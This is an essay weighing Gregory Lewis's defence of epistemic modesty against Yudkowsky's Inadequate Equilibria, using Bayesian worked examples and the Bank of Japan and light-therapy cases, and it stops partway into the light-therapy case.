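# Does Expert Consensus Deserve Weight Where No One Is Rewarded for Being Right?

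## Deferring to experts and the case against modesty

Deferring to experts means adopting a view because people with special knowledge hold it, rather than relying mainly on one's own assessment of the evidence. Nearly everyone defers about drug doses and the age of the Earth. But when should people keep their own view if they have looked into a matter, reached a conclusion and then found that the experts disagree?

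In autumn 2017, Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person who disagrees with expert consensus should almost always give up the disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, argued in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same autumn, that it depends on how the experts form their opinion. In his view, an outsider, meaning someone who doesn't belong to the profession people normally consult on a question, should expect to lose an argument with an institution that rewards correct answers. Where no such reward exists, expert consensus carries less weight, and an outsider may sometimes know better. Yudkowsky calls the position he opposes "modest epistemology", the view that one's beliefs should follow the balance of expert or peer opinion, with little extra weight for one's own reasoning.

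### Two ways to defer

A person who defers to an expert may replace their own judgment with the expert's or treat the expert's view as one more piece of evidence. The two approaches can lead to quite different conclusions.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends replacement. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than just joining them. She calls this preemption and models it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Suppose a walker thinks a mushroom is an edible species because of its colour and smell, but a mycologist says it is a poisonous relative. Under preemption, the walker now believes it is poisonous on the mycologist's word alone. The walker would set aside the colour and smell even if they too had suggested that it was poisonous. Anne Baril explains in her review of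 Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* that the reason is also independent of content. If the mycologist had said "edible", the walker would have had the same kind of reason to believe that. A thermometer can also be an authority in this sense.

For Zagzebski, a title alone does not confer this status. One of her two tests is whether I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself. The other is whether deferring is more likely to give me a belief that survives my later reflection. The person who defers has to make that judgment before deferring.

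On the evidence view, the walker still counts their own observations, and the weight of the expert's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the opinion is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the walker's inspection gave odds of 4 to 1 that the mushroom is edible, and mycologists call such a specimen poisonous 90% of the time when it is poisonous and 2% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 45, so the odds of poison go from 1:4 to 45:4 and the probability rises from 20% to about 92%. With a poor expert, who says "poisonous" 60% of the time when it is and 40% of the time when it is not, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability reaches about 27%. The walker would still think the mushroom edible, but it would be foolish to eat it with a 27% chance of poison.

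The multiplication assumes that the expert's verdict adds new evidence. If the mycologist relied on the same colour and smell, the walker who multiplies counts that evidence twice, a problem that defenders of preemption emphasize. Their critics answer that an amateur who has done some reading can have a reason that adds support even after the expert's verdict. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) treats the dispute over preemption as unresolved.

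*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) draws a related distinction between two kinds of adviser. To treat an adviser as a "guru" is to defer to her completely, believing what one expects she would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. An "epistemic peer", who is merely one's equal, should get the same weight as oneself. Lewis builds his case from this treatment of peers.

### Lewis's case for modesty

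Some modesty is hard to reject. Someone who thinks the rubbish goes out on Thursday, but sees every neighbour's bins on the kerb on Tuesday, has reason to reconsider. Lewis goes much further. He holds that in virtually all cases the balance of opinion among one's peers and superiors should dominate one's credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability), and that one's own conviction should count for no more than a single peer's.

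His main argument is from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one particular tree. Adam still gives a probability of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. An onlooker, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6, and over 10,000 such trees he would make smaller errors this way than by leaning towards Adam or Beatrice. Adam also knows that Beatrice is his peer, and the right credence on shared evidence should not depend on who holds it, so Adam should say 0.6 too.

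This seems to discard evidence, since Adam has seen the leaves and Oliver has not. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he concluded from the leaves. If Adam averages the two figures and then raises the result because the leaves still look oak-like to him, he counts that evidence twice.

Plain averaging is an approximation, and Lewis admits that it fails in some cases. In one example, which he takes from the software developer Hal Finney, someone flips two coins out of sight and tells two people the result of a different coin each. Both hear "heads", so both report a probability of one half that both coins landed heads. Averaging their reports gives one half, but the correct answer is 1. Anyone who heard "tails" would have reported zero, so each person can infer that the other also heard "heads". Lewis expects a more exact rule for combining opinions to give roughly the same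 advice as averaging in ordinary cases.

Pooling helps more as the number of guesses grows. If guesses scatter around the true value with standard deviation *σ* and their errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses has an expected error of about *σ*/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to roughly a third of a single guess's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This is why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar usually beats nearly every individual guess, and Lewis thinks credences behave similarly.

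Experts have spent years on the subject, so they are usually not the reader's peers. Lewis compares their brains to an atomic clock and the layman's to a sundial. Someone who has read the atomic clock learns effectively nothing more about the time from the sundial. Lewis never says that an expert's view replaces one's own reasons, but if the gap in ability is wide enough, a careful weighing of all the evidence gives the layman's own impression a weight close to zero, and the two forms of deference lead to nearly the same result in practice.

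Lewis uses the minimum wage as one illustration. A student who has just taken introductory economics may think it obvious that a minimum wage destroys jobs. Yet a poll of 38 American economists found them about evenly split on whether it would hurt low-skilled employment, and leaning in its favour overall. The economists know the introductory argument, so Lewis says the more likely explanation is that they also know things the student does not.

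Lewis asks people to follow an idealized consensus, which is more than a headcount. To explain it, he imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the same correct credence. Overnight, each loses some information or reasoning power and picks up some bias. In the morning their views are scattered and nobody remembers the original figure. To recover it, they should collect everyone's present view, give more weight to those who kept more of their ability, and correct for any bias that one group shows and the others lack. If the abler ones lean higher, the original figure was probably higher still. Real people were never perfect reasoners, but they all fall short in different ways, and Lewis thinks the same method gives them their best estimate of what a perfect reasoner would believe.

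The reconstruction can take a lot of work. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would generally have denied that a bomb many orders of magnitude stronger was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have affirmed it. Lewis suggests asking whether the question belongs more to physics than to explosives, whether specialists from one side changed their minds after talking to the other, and what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments acted as if the physicists were right. His rougher rule for everyday use is to find the plausible class of experts and believe what they converge on, or to have little confidence in any answer if they do not converge.

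People who defer to experts can still think for themselves. Lewis separates the credence one has "by my lights" from the credence one has all things considered, and he wants people to report the first and act on the second. If they report the second, others may count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam's own credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, and Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing Adam. Charlie, a third peer whose own credence is 0.4, then averages the group. The three private views average 0.53, but if Charlie uses Beatrice's revised figure he gets 0.6, because part of Adam's opinion is counted twice. The separation also leaves researchers free to develop minority theories. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on monetary policy but says that if he were dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

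The few exceptions to deferring to experts are trivial observations, personal tastes, and questions that hardly anyone has studied. Experts' faults do not by themselves justify another exception, because a critic may have the same faults without the experts' knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's benchmark

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is the main source for the opposing argument. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is about when a person should expect to be able to do something unusually well. Yudkowsky takes his method from the economics of markets and begins with an old joke. One economist points out a $20 bill on the street, and another replies that it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already.

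On an ordinary street, the second economist is wrong. Yudkowsky asked about twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill, and five had, one of them twice. Anyone who sees a bill on a quiet pavement should pick it up without worrying that it is arrogant to think they noticed what earlier passers-by missed. But suppose a bill seems to have lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours, while thousands of people who would like $20 walked past. It is probably fake or glued down, and anyone who thinks instead that nobody else wanted the money should start to doubt their own judgment.

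Yudkowsky thinks the closest thing to that station floor is the short-term relative pricing of heavily traded shares, meaning what one company in the S&P 500 index will be worth against the others over the next three months. He considers this the best estimation humans do, for several reasons. Firms offer millions of dollars to recruit people with physics doctorates, then pay them large bonuses for performance, especially for beating a baseline. Traders learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. They have enormous computing power and long historical records. The price combines what all of them know. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, a trader who finds a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars, and the trades that exploit the error also remove it. Thousands of people are free to make such trades, and no central body can forbid them.

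The qualifiers "short-term" and "relative" both matter. Over a short horizon, traders soon learn whether they were right. Employers usually judge share traders against the stock market, so traders are not under the same pressure to price shares as a whole correctly relative to bonds, and Yudkowsky is much less sure that this pricing is reasonable.

Yudkowsky, the leading critic of modesty, defers to the market where trading is heavy. He accepts its estimates there "as though they were my own" and regards any contrary thought of his as folly, which is very close to preemption. He says that he cannot predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months, and that an uncle who boasts of tripling his money by skill was lucky or took a risk he did not notice. But he denies that other institutions deserve the same deference merely because they are eminent. His main example is the Bank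 of Japan, whose governors earn no bonus when the economy does better.

### Efficient, exploitable, adequate

To say where the market comparison holds and where it breaks down, Yudkowsky uses three terms.

A price is *efficient*, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot predict the average of its future changes. An efficient price may still move sharply. For example, a share might have a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so nobody with only this information can expect to gain by buying or selling, although the price will move half the time. A company insider with secret knowledge might predict the change, which would make the price inefficient for the insider but still efficient for everyone else.

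An error is *exploitable* if someone who spots it can profit from it, usually correcting it in the process. Traders usually exploit an overpriced share by short selling, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. The extra selling pushes the price down. Where nobody can sell short, a share can stay predictably overpriced.

Houses can stay overpriced because people who expect prices to fall cannot bet against them. Yudkowsky imagines a boom town in which 20,000 buyers, all convinced that prices only go up, compete for 10,000 houses. Another 10,000 people, all fund managers, foresee that the local oil business may collapse. They can refuse to buy, but they cannot borrow a particular house, sell it and return it next year, so the optimists keep bidding until half of them drop out. A frothy housing market has many overpriced houses but few bargains,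 because many investors could buy a house offered for far less than its future price. The people who can act on the overpricing are existing owners, who can sell.

He gives the real example of Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup that raised $41 million, including $20 million from the well-known investment firm Sequoia Capital. Commenters on Hacker News, an internet forum, predicted failure almost as soon as the news broke. The company did fail, and its team of 20 went to Apple for $7 million. The commenters had judged the company better than the professional investors had, but they could not profit from it because in 2017 there was no way to sell startup shares short.

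Fees can also keep an error from being corrected. At one point in the 2016 presidential campaign, the betting market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger international market BetFair gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying Clinton shares on PredictIt. After a 10% fee on profits, a 5% fee on withdrawals, a limit of $850 per contract and his income taxes, the expected gain was not much more than $30, too little to be worth the trouble. Other people presumably made the same calculation, and the gap between the markets remained.

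Yudkowsky calls a part of society *adequate* if people in it have already made the obvious cheap improvements of a given kind. Whether it is adequate depends on the standard used. He would call a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, for example, if people there had already taken up every obvious measure that saves more than 10,000 lives for less than $100,000. A system that meets this standard might still fail a stricter one.

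An inadequate system usually can't be exploited for money or prestige. In Yudkowsky's simplified picture of academic research, scientists compete for citations and grantmakers compete for prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige can go undone for years, though everyone involved would be glad to see it done. A newcomer with the idea finds no spare funding or journal space, because others are already competing for all of it.

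Whether a field is adequate also affects what an outsider can infer when its experts do not mention an idea. If the field is adequate at finding cheap treatments, one that no doctor mentions probably does not work, but if it is inadequate, perhaps nobody has tried the treatment. Yudkowsky assumed the second was possible when he hung well over a hundred lamps in his home to treat his wife's winter depression. He did not expect the idea to make him rich or famous, but he thought it quite possible that no researcher had ever tested it.

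## The argument, premise by premise

When Yudkowsky hung up his lamps, he made two separate judgments. He decided that the silence of doctors told him little about whether much brighter light would work, and he decided that his own reasoning was good enough to act on. His wider case against modesty has the same two parts. He doesn't write it out as a list, but it takes four premises:

1. A consensus deserves weight in proportion to how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false.
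2. Without an institution that rewards correct answers, that ratio is close to one.
3. No institution rewards correct answers to the question at hand.
4. Where expert consensus carries little weight, a careful outsider may rely on his or her own judgment.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the consensus on this question carries little weight. The conclusion that the outsider may judge alone also requires premise 4, the license premise.

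A person can agree that the consensus carries little weight and still deny that an outsider may rely on her own judgment instead. A broken thermometer gives me no information about my child's temperature, but that doesn't make my hand on her forehead any more accurate. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether our situation is hopeless if all the experts on a question may be biased or have interests that differ from ours, and suggests that we are often, if not mostly, in that situation. Someone in it could also decide that nobody, including herself, knows the answer.

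### How much a verdict is worth

The ratio in premise 1 is the likelihood ratio that gave the mycologist's word its weight. When it equals one, the experts are just as likely to say what they say whether the claim is true or false. Goldman (2001) has an example that fits in *Experts*. A driver is resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road, so he might have called out "red Ford" whatever was going past.

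Real experts are rarely that bad, so the cases in between are worth working through. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on a claim, then finds reasons that favour it 4 to 1, which raises her probability to 80%. She then learns that the experts reject it. If they are right about such claims 95% of the time, they reject 95% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, so their rejection counts 19 to 1 against the claim. Her odds fall from 4:1 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. If they are right only 60% of the time, their rejection counts 1.5 to 1 against, and her odds fall to 4:1.5, a probability of about 73%.

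| How often the experts are right | Ratio against the claim | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 73% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4% |

She ends up at 50% when the experts' ratio equals her own. So the weaker her reasons are, the closer to one the experts' ratio must be before she can ignore it. If her reasons favoured the claim only 1.2 to 1, she would start at 55%, and even the experts who are right 60% of the time would bring her down to 44%.

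In forensic science, experts often work out the ratio themselves. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, point out that many articles and textbooks explain how to express evidence as a ratio between two competing propositions, but few explicitly address how a lawyer, judge or juror should use the number. Someone who hears that a profession rejects a claim isn't given a number, and must estimate it from what she knows about the profession. Premise 2 offers her a shortcut, which is to check whether anyone rewards correct answers and, if nobody does, to put the ratio near one.

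The table assumes that the experts are as good at recognizing true claims as false ones, which they may not be. Suppose outsiders send a profession 2,000 new ideas, of which 100 are good. The profession rejects 99% of the bad ideas, but also 90% of the good ones. It is right about 1,891 of the 2,000, or nearly 95%. But a good idea is almost as likely to be rejected as a bad one, so a rejection should divide the odds that an idea is good by only 1.1. Anyone who divided them by 19 because the profession is right 95% of the time would give its judgment far too much weight.

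A rejected idea is still probably bad, even though the consensus carries almost no weight here, because only one idea in 20 was good to begin with. The odds that it is good therefore start at 1:19. If its proponent has reasons that favour it 4 to 1, the probability that it is good is about 16% after the rejection.

As in the mushroom example, the multiplication is correct only if the outsider's reasons and the experts' verdict are separate evidence. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a claim is 90% probable given one piece of evidence alone and 9% probable given another alone, calculating its probability given both also requires knowing how the two pieces of evidence are related.

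Suppose the experts have already considered everything the outsider noticed. If she treats them as gurus in Elga's sense, she has no extra evidence to add to their view, so she drops her 4 to 1 and ends up at 5% with the better experts and 40% with the poorer ones. With the poorer experts, whether she thinks the claim likely or unlikely depends on whether they had already considered her evidence.

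Yudkowsky's "Argument Screens Off Authority" teaches the opposite lesson, that a person who can follow an argument herself learns little more about the claim from hearing that an authority accepts it. Which lesson applies depends on who has understood the argument. If poor experts heard the outsider's argument without understanding it, the argument still counts for something after their verdict.

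Premise 2 has a further difficulty, because a consensus consists of many opinions. Suppose ten experts are each right only 60% of the time but make their mistakes independently. If all ten reject the claim, the ratio is 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58 to 1. The outsider's probability for the claim then falls to about 6%, lower than if a single expert who is right 95% of the time had rejected it.

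Agreement is much weaker evidence if the experts copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A layperson who counts a hundred followers has still heard only one opinion. He adds that a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it uncritically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that agreement adds nothing when people aren't independent. A follower's agreement might add something, for instance, if she would have left the guru on catching him in an obvious blunder. Her staying would then be weak evidence that he hasn't made one.

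A large consensus therefore has a ratio close to one only if the experts are unreliable and also copy one another or share a bias. Poor incentives can cause copying or a shared bias, for instance if everyone in a field wins grants by giving the same answer, but the mere absence of a reward for accuracy does not. A hundred badly motivated people who make unrelated mistakes would seldom all agree on a falsehood.

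### Whether accuracy needs a reward

Yudkowsky's best example of accuracy is the stock market, which combines large rewards with fast feedback and free entry. If these conditions together produce prices that an outsider can't beat, they are *sufficient* for accuracy. But Premise 2 requires rewards to be *necessary* for accuracy, and the market example doesn't show that, because other conditions might produce accuracy without rewards.

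The contrast with the Bank of Japan leaves the same gap. The governors' missing bonus is only one of the ways the bank differs from the market in *Inadequacy and Modesty*. One committee controls Japan's monetary policy, and no outsider can make a billion dollars by correcting its error. Yudkowsky's friend "John", who questioned his criticism of the bank, said that macroeconomic data tend to be thin and predictions poor, which would make it hard for the governors to learn from their results. If they did make a serious mistake, the cause may have been the missing bonus, the lack of competition or the poor feedback. Nobody can separate these causes by comparing two institutions that differ in all three.

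Rewards aren't sufficient for accuracy either. Sequoia Capital had invested millions in Color Labs and still judged the company less well than forum commenters with nothing at stake. The lack of short selling explains why the price stayed too high, but it doesn't explain Sequoia's mistake, because Sequoia could have declined to invest. This is only one company, and people who dismiss every new startup will often be right, but the case still counts against the view that accuracy depends on pay.

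People are sometimes accurate with no reward at all. Without his blindfold, Goldman's bystander would name the passing cars correctly because he could see them, and a botanist can recognize an oak without being paid to get it right. A defender of premise 2 could reply that it was only meant to cover questions where finding the answer takes long and tedious work, or where some other reward, such as the approval of colleagues, pulls people towards a wrong answer. This version is more plausible but covers fewer questions. Even on hard questions, curiosity or professional pride may be enough to get the work done, and we would need evidence to know whether it is.

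An outsider can also learn about experts in ways that have little to do with their rewards. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree:

- the arguments they give
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials and other assessments of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The lack of a reward for accuracy is evidence about experts' interests. It leaves the other four kinds of evidence intact, and even people who know very little about the subject can use some of them. For example, Goldman thinks that a layperson can learn something from a debate she can't follow in detail if one expert answers every point and the other doesn't. If she also knows that most of the first expert's past predictions came true, it would be strange to put the ratio near one just because nobody had rewarded those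 predictions.

### A strong version and a weak version

Premise 2 as it stands is the strong version, on which expert consensus deserves no weight if no one is rewarded for being right. On a weaker version, an outsider who learns that nobody rewards accuracy should stop presuming that the experts are competent, but she hasn't yet learned that they are incompetent. Guerrero makes a similar distinction about sincerity, noting that lacking a good reason to trust an expert is not always the same as having a good reason to distrust her.

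Yudkowsky's text supports the weak version. He writes that competence among the Bank of Japan's governors would have been "no surprise", but that incompetence wouldn't have surprised him much either. Economic theory didn't seem to him to predict that they must act wisely for the good of the country, which is very different from predicting that they would act foolishly.

Yudkowsky's more general thesis about "civilizational inadequacy" has the same form. Roughly, he says we shouldn't be surprised to find a central bank's professional economists getting policy wrong, even with trillions of dollars at stake. This holds even when highly regarded economists have criticized the policy in print, widely accepted theories explain the mistake, and the government has pressed the bank to change course. One commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* read him similarly, as saying that the incentives for competence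 were too weak to allow a confident prediction in either direction, so he could take evidence of bad policy more or less at face value.

The two versions give different numbers. Suppose the outsider's own reasons favor the claim 4 to 1, and neither competence nor incompetence in the experts would surprise her. She thinks they are equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. She should then expect them to reject a false claim 77.5% of the time and a true one 22.5% of the time. Their rejection counts about 3.4 to 1 against the claim, which nearly cancels her own reasons and lowers her confidence from 80% to about 54%. On the strong version, the ratio would have been close to one, and she would have stayed near 80%.

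She might object that the disagreement itself suggests that the experts are poor, and she would be right. Given her reasons, she would expect good experts to reject the claim 23% of the time and poor ones 44% of the time, so their rejection raises the probability that they are poor from 50% to about 66%. But the figure of 54% already includes this. If she repeats the calculation with her new, lower opinion of the experts, she gets 61%, and if she keeps repeating it she approaches 73%, the figure for experts she *knows* to be poor. Each time, she is using the same reasons again to discredit the people who disagree with her, without having learned anything new.

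To move further from the experts, she needs new evidence about them or the claim. Yudkowsky had such evidence in the Japanese case. He had seen some of the economics bloggers who criticized the bank make correct predictions, and their reasoning seemed sound as far as he could follow it. In Goldman's terms, he was relying on track records and arguments. The governors' pay mattered mainly because it gave him no strong reason to set this evidence aside, and the weak version of premise 2 is enough for that.

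The strong version gives no weight to agreement within any group that nobody rewards for being right. He mentions no institution that rewarded the bloggers for accuracy, so the strong version would have given him less reason to listen to them. On the weak version, he could check how their earlier predictions had turned out and trust them accordingly.

Under the strong version, an outsider who has established premise 3 can set a consensus aside without learning anything else about the field. Under the weak version, she can conclude only that the consensus might carry little weight, and that she should look at the experts' record and arguments before deciding. This helps answer someone who insists that a central bank must know what it is doing, but she still has to do most of the work of assessing the consensus.

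### The question and the outsider

Premise 3 is about a particular question, so an outsider can't establish it by finding fault with a profession in general. Even share traders have less incentive to be right when they compare shares with bonds. The premise can hold for a question because answering it is nobody's job, because the people whose job it is earn the same whatever they answer, or because nobody finds out which answer was right.

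It is also not enough to show that one group of experts goes unrewarded for being right. *Inadequacy and Modesty* includes an imaginary conversation in which a cynical economist asks Yudkowsky how he makes money from knowing better than the Bank of Japan. He replies that he can't, because investors also know that the bank's policy is bad and have priced Japanese shares accordingly. If that is true, investors had a strong incentive to judge correctly how the policy would affect Japanese companies, and they agreed with him. Premise 3 then fails for that question, and he has a case for deferring to investors rather than central bankers.

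Premise 3 is also easy to accept on weak evidence. Later in *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky warns that anyone who becomes even slightly less self-critical can invent an argument that almost any part of society is inadequate. He says people who mock hedge-fund managers for the financial system's obvious faults still can't double their money trading large American shares. So it matters whether the outsider looked as hard for evidence that experts are rewarded for being right as for evidence that they aren't.

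The license premise introduces the outsider's own ability, which the argument has not used until now. If the experts' ratio is exactly one, she stays at the 80% she reached from her own reasons, but that figure rests on her estimate that those reasons favoured the claim 4 to 1. If they really favoured it only 1.5 to 1, she should be at 60%. She can't work out which figure is right just by learning that the experts are unreliable, and whether their unreliability can justify relying on her own judgment is a separate question.

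It also matters what "judging alone" involves. Goldman's layperson either has no opinion on the experts' subject or doesn't trust her opinion enough to use it, so being allowed to follow her own view would help her little. She can only try to work out which expert to believe. Yudkowsky did much the same in the Japanese case. When the cynical economist asks whether he thinks he knows better than the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky says yes, then corrects himself, saying that he has read economics blogs and believes he has identified which bloggers know better, including Scott Sumner.

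## Bad decisions and mistaken beliefs: three cases

Yudkowsky trusted Sumner over the Bank of Japan because he thought the bank was getting its policy wrong. But people can make a bad decision without believing anything false. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that she is nearly sure her patient doesn't need. The order doesn't reflect her opinion of the patient's health, and a patient who could get her honest opinion would have good reason to believe it.

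An outsider who says the experts are wrong may mean that their institution acts badly, when another action would serve its purpose better, or that the experts believe something false. Premise 2 is about belief. It is the claim that without a reward for accuracy, expert agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true. If the experts know the truth and their institution acts badly anyway, the case doesn't support premise 2, because an outsider who adopted their beliefs would have been right.

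Most of the explanations in *Inadequate Equilibria* are about action. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes Yudkowsky's list in his 2017 *Book Review*. Sometimes the people who decide would gain little by deciding well, or can't reliably get information that somebody else has. Some systems have faults in so many places that nobody can improve them by acting alone. All of this can happen even when someone, often an expert, knows what to do.

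In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he thinks a random blogger could plausibly be right about the Bank of Japan, since even insiders who knew the blogger was right would find it hard to act on it. In that case the bank's policy is poor evidence of what its economists think. Aaronson also doubts that perverse incentives explain most bad decisions. He estimates that about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies came down to an "empty skull", a single official who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This is only his impression of his own disputes, but if he is right, we can't infer either the experts' beliefs or their rewards from many bad decisions.

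### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan began in a footnote to his paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy can grow, and he left Japan out because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. His friend John suggested other reasons for Japan's slump, such as an ageing and shrinking population, the small share of women in paid work, and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky believed the bank's mistake was costing the country trillions of dollars.

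The missing bonus might explain a lack of effort by the central bank's governors, but not why they resisted their own government and persisted in such a costly mistake. One reader of *Inadequacy and Modesty* asked what incentive they had to resist, since officials with nothing at stake would presumably have given in.

Alexander's answer is prestige. Central bankers, he writes, regard tight money as virtuous and loose money as rather irresponsible. He invents a set of payoffs for a banker who cares about his reputation:

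| | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

A banker gets full credit for either policy if it works. If the economy collapses, colleagues forgive the banker who chose the respectable policy and blame the one who gambled.

Let *p* be the banker's probability that tight money brings a boom, and *q* his probability that loose money does. Tight money is then worth 10*p* to him, and loose money is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10. He prefers loose money only if 20*q* − 10 > 10*p*, or *q* > (1 + *p*)/2. If *p* is 0.2, *q* must exceed 0.6.

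Suppose he puts *q* at 0.5. He then thinks that loose money makes a boom two and a half times as likely as tight money does, but he expects 2 points from tight money and none from loose money, so he keeps money tight. A banker who cared only about the economy would switch once *q* passed 0.2. Bankers who put *q* between 0.2 and 0.6 agree with their critics that loose money is more likely to work, but they still keep money tight. An outsider who sees the bank keep money tight therefore can't conclude that the bankers think it is the better policy.

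Alexander concludes that everybody, including the bankers, can know that looser money is right while money stays tight. His own numbers don't quite support this. A banker who was certain that loose money would bring a boom would expect 10 points from it and only 2 from tight money, so he would loosen out of self-interest. Making the penalty for a failed gamble four times as large raises the probability of success he needs from 0.6 to 0.84, but certainty would still be enough. The payoffs can therefore explain why bankers pass up a policy they think promising, but not why they would pass up one they are sure will work.

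The governors may also have sincerely disagreed with their critics. Some readers of *Inadequacy and Modesty* thought so and attributed the policy to a belief in austerity. Another pointed to Sumner's suggestion that central banks worry about needing a bailout if their balance sheets grow too large. If the critics were right about the economics, the first explanation means the governors were mistaken, while the second means they may have understood the economics and kept money tight to protect the bank. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from the decision alone.

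It is easier to find out what other economists thought. While writing the chapter, Yudkowsky discovered that Nobel laureates had also criticized Japan's monetary policy. He imagines a defender of modesty replying that reasonable dissent normally works this way, with mainstream experts opposing an institution. The reply seems right in this case. Lewis asks people to follow the whole relevant class of experts, and the governors of one central bank are a small part of the world's monetary economists. If that wider class on balance disagreed with the bank, a modest person would have sided with Yudkowsky.

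Yudkowsky admits that the example is unfair to modesty for a related reason. Governments rarely try his proposals, and when they do, they will pick the most respectable ones. A reader showed how this could inflate an outsider's record. Suppose someone has 50 ideas for policies, and governments adopt ten, of which eight work. That record looks impressive even if any expert could have seen that 30 of the 50 ideas were foolish.

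Yudkowsky also cites low share prices as evidence of agreement, but they are weak evidence on their own, because the ageing population John points to would lower them too. A change in prices when the policy changed would be better evidence, and Sumner has since said that Japanese shares did respond to the later policy change as though it was boosting growth.

That change came in 2013, less than a month after John's comment. The bank had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and Japan had a new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, who had made monetary policy part of his election platform. The bank set out to double the money supply by buying huge numbers of bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real output (output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. He concludes that the economy had been running that far below its capacity because it had too little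 money.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession after the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Yudkowsky had also cited a 2017 article that focused on employment, but Barnett found the effect hard to see in the employment data too. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022, apart from a brief jump in April 2014 that Barnett attributes to a sales tax increase.

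Barnett objects that Yudkowsky used the episode as one of his two main examples of knowing better than the experts, and told readers that events had proved him right when they hadn't. Barnett doesn't say that the bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner.

Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He said Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, so he would expect growth to slow too, and a steady trend could hide a real benefit. Unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006, and the economy had held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after an earlier one. Paul Krugman, whose views on monetary policy differ greatly from Sumner's, also thought that Kuroda's policy had worked to some extent, Sumner said. But Sumner, the economist on whom Yudkowsky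 had relied, thought the figure of trillions of dollars was too high.

How wrong the figure is depends on what kind of damage the old policy did. Japan's yearly output was about $5 trillion. If tight money kept output 1% below what it could have been, the country lost about $50 billion a year, which would take twenty years to add up to $1 trillion. If tight money instead cut growth by a percentage point every year, the loss would have been about $50 billion in the first year, $100 billion in the second and so on, passing $1 trillion in total after six years. But Sumner holds that the money supply doesn't affect real output in the long run, so on his view losses of the second kind can't keep growing.

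Yudkowsky's defenders also replied that nobody ever tried his policy. He and Sumner wanted money loose enough to raise inflation, and inflation hardly rose. The defenders read his prediction as "if the bank does this, the economy will recover", and since the bank did only part of it, they considered the prediction untested. Barnett accepted that the bank may not have gone far enough, but argued that the theory had still been tested, because the bank had plainly begun a large expansion. If the old policy had really cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had an effect plainly visible on a graph.

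Barnett doesn't seem to me to overstate either point. The two replies are compatible because the data fit a modest benefit from a partial correction, but not a huge benefit.

Sumner, Krugman and Barnett all think that some loosening was right, which suggests that the bank decided badly while much of the wider profession was close to the truth. An outsider who followed the profession would have done well. Yudkowsky went wrong where he went beyond the profession's view, on the size of the loss and on a growth trend that anyone could have looked up.

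### Winter depression

By 2014 Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had tried sitting in front of a light box for an hour a day, but it hadn't relieved her winter depression. Spending time in Chile, where she got more sunlight, did help. Yudkowsky reasoned that she might need much more light than the box gave. He spent roughly $600 to hang 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, each about as bright as an old 60-watt bulb.

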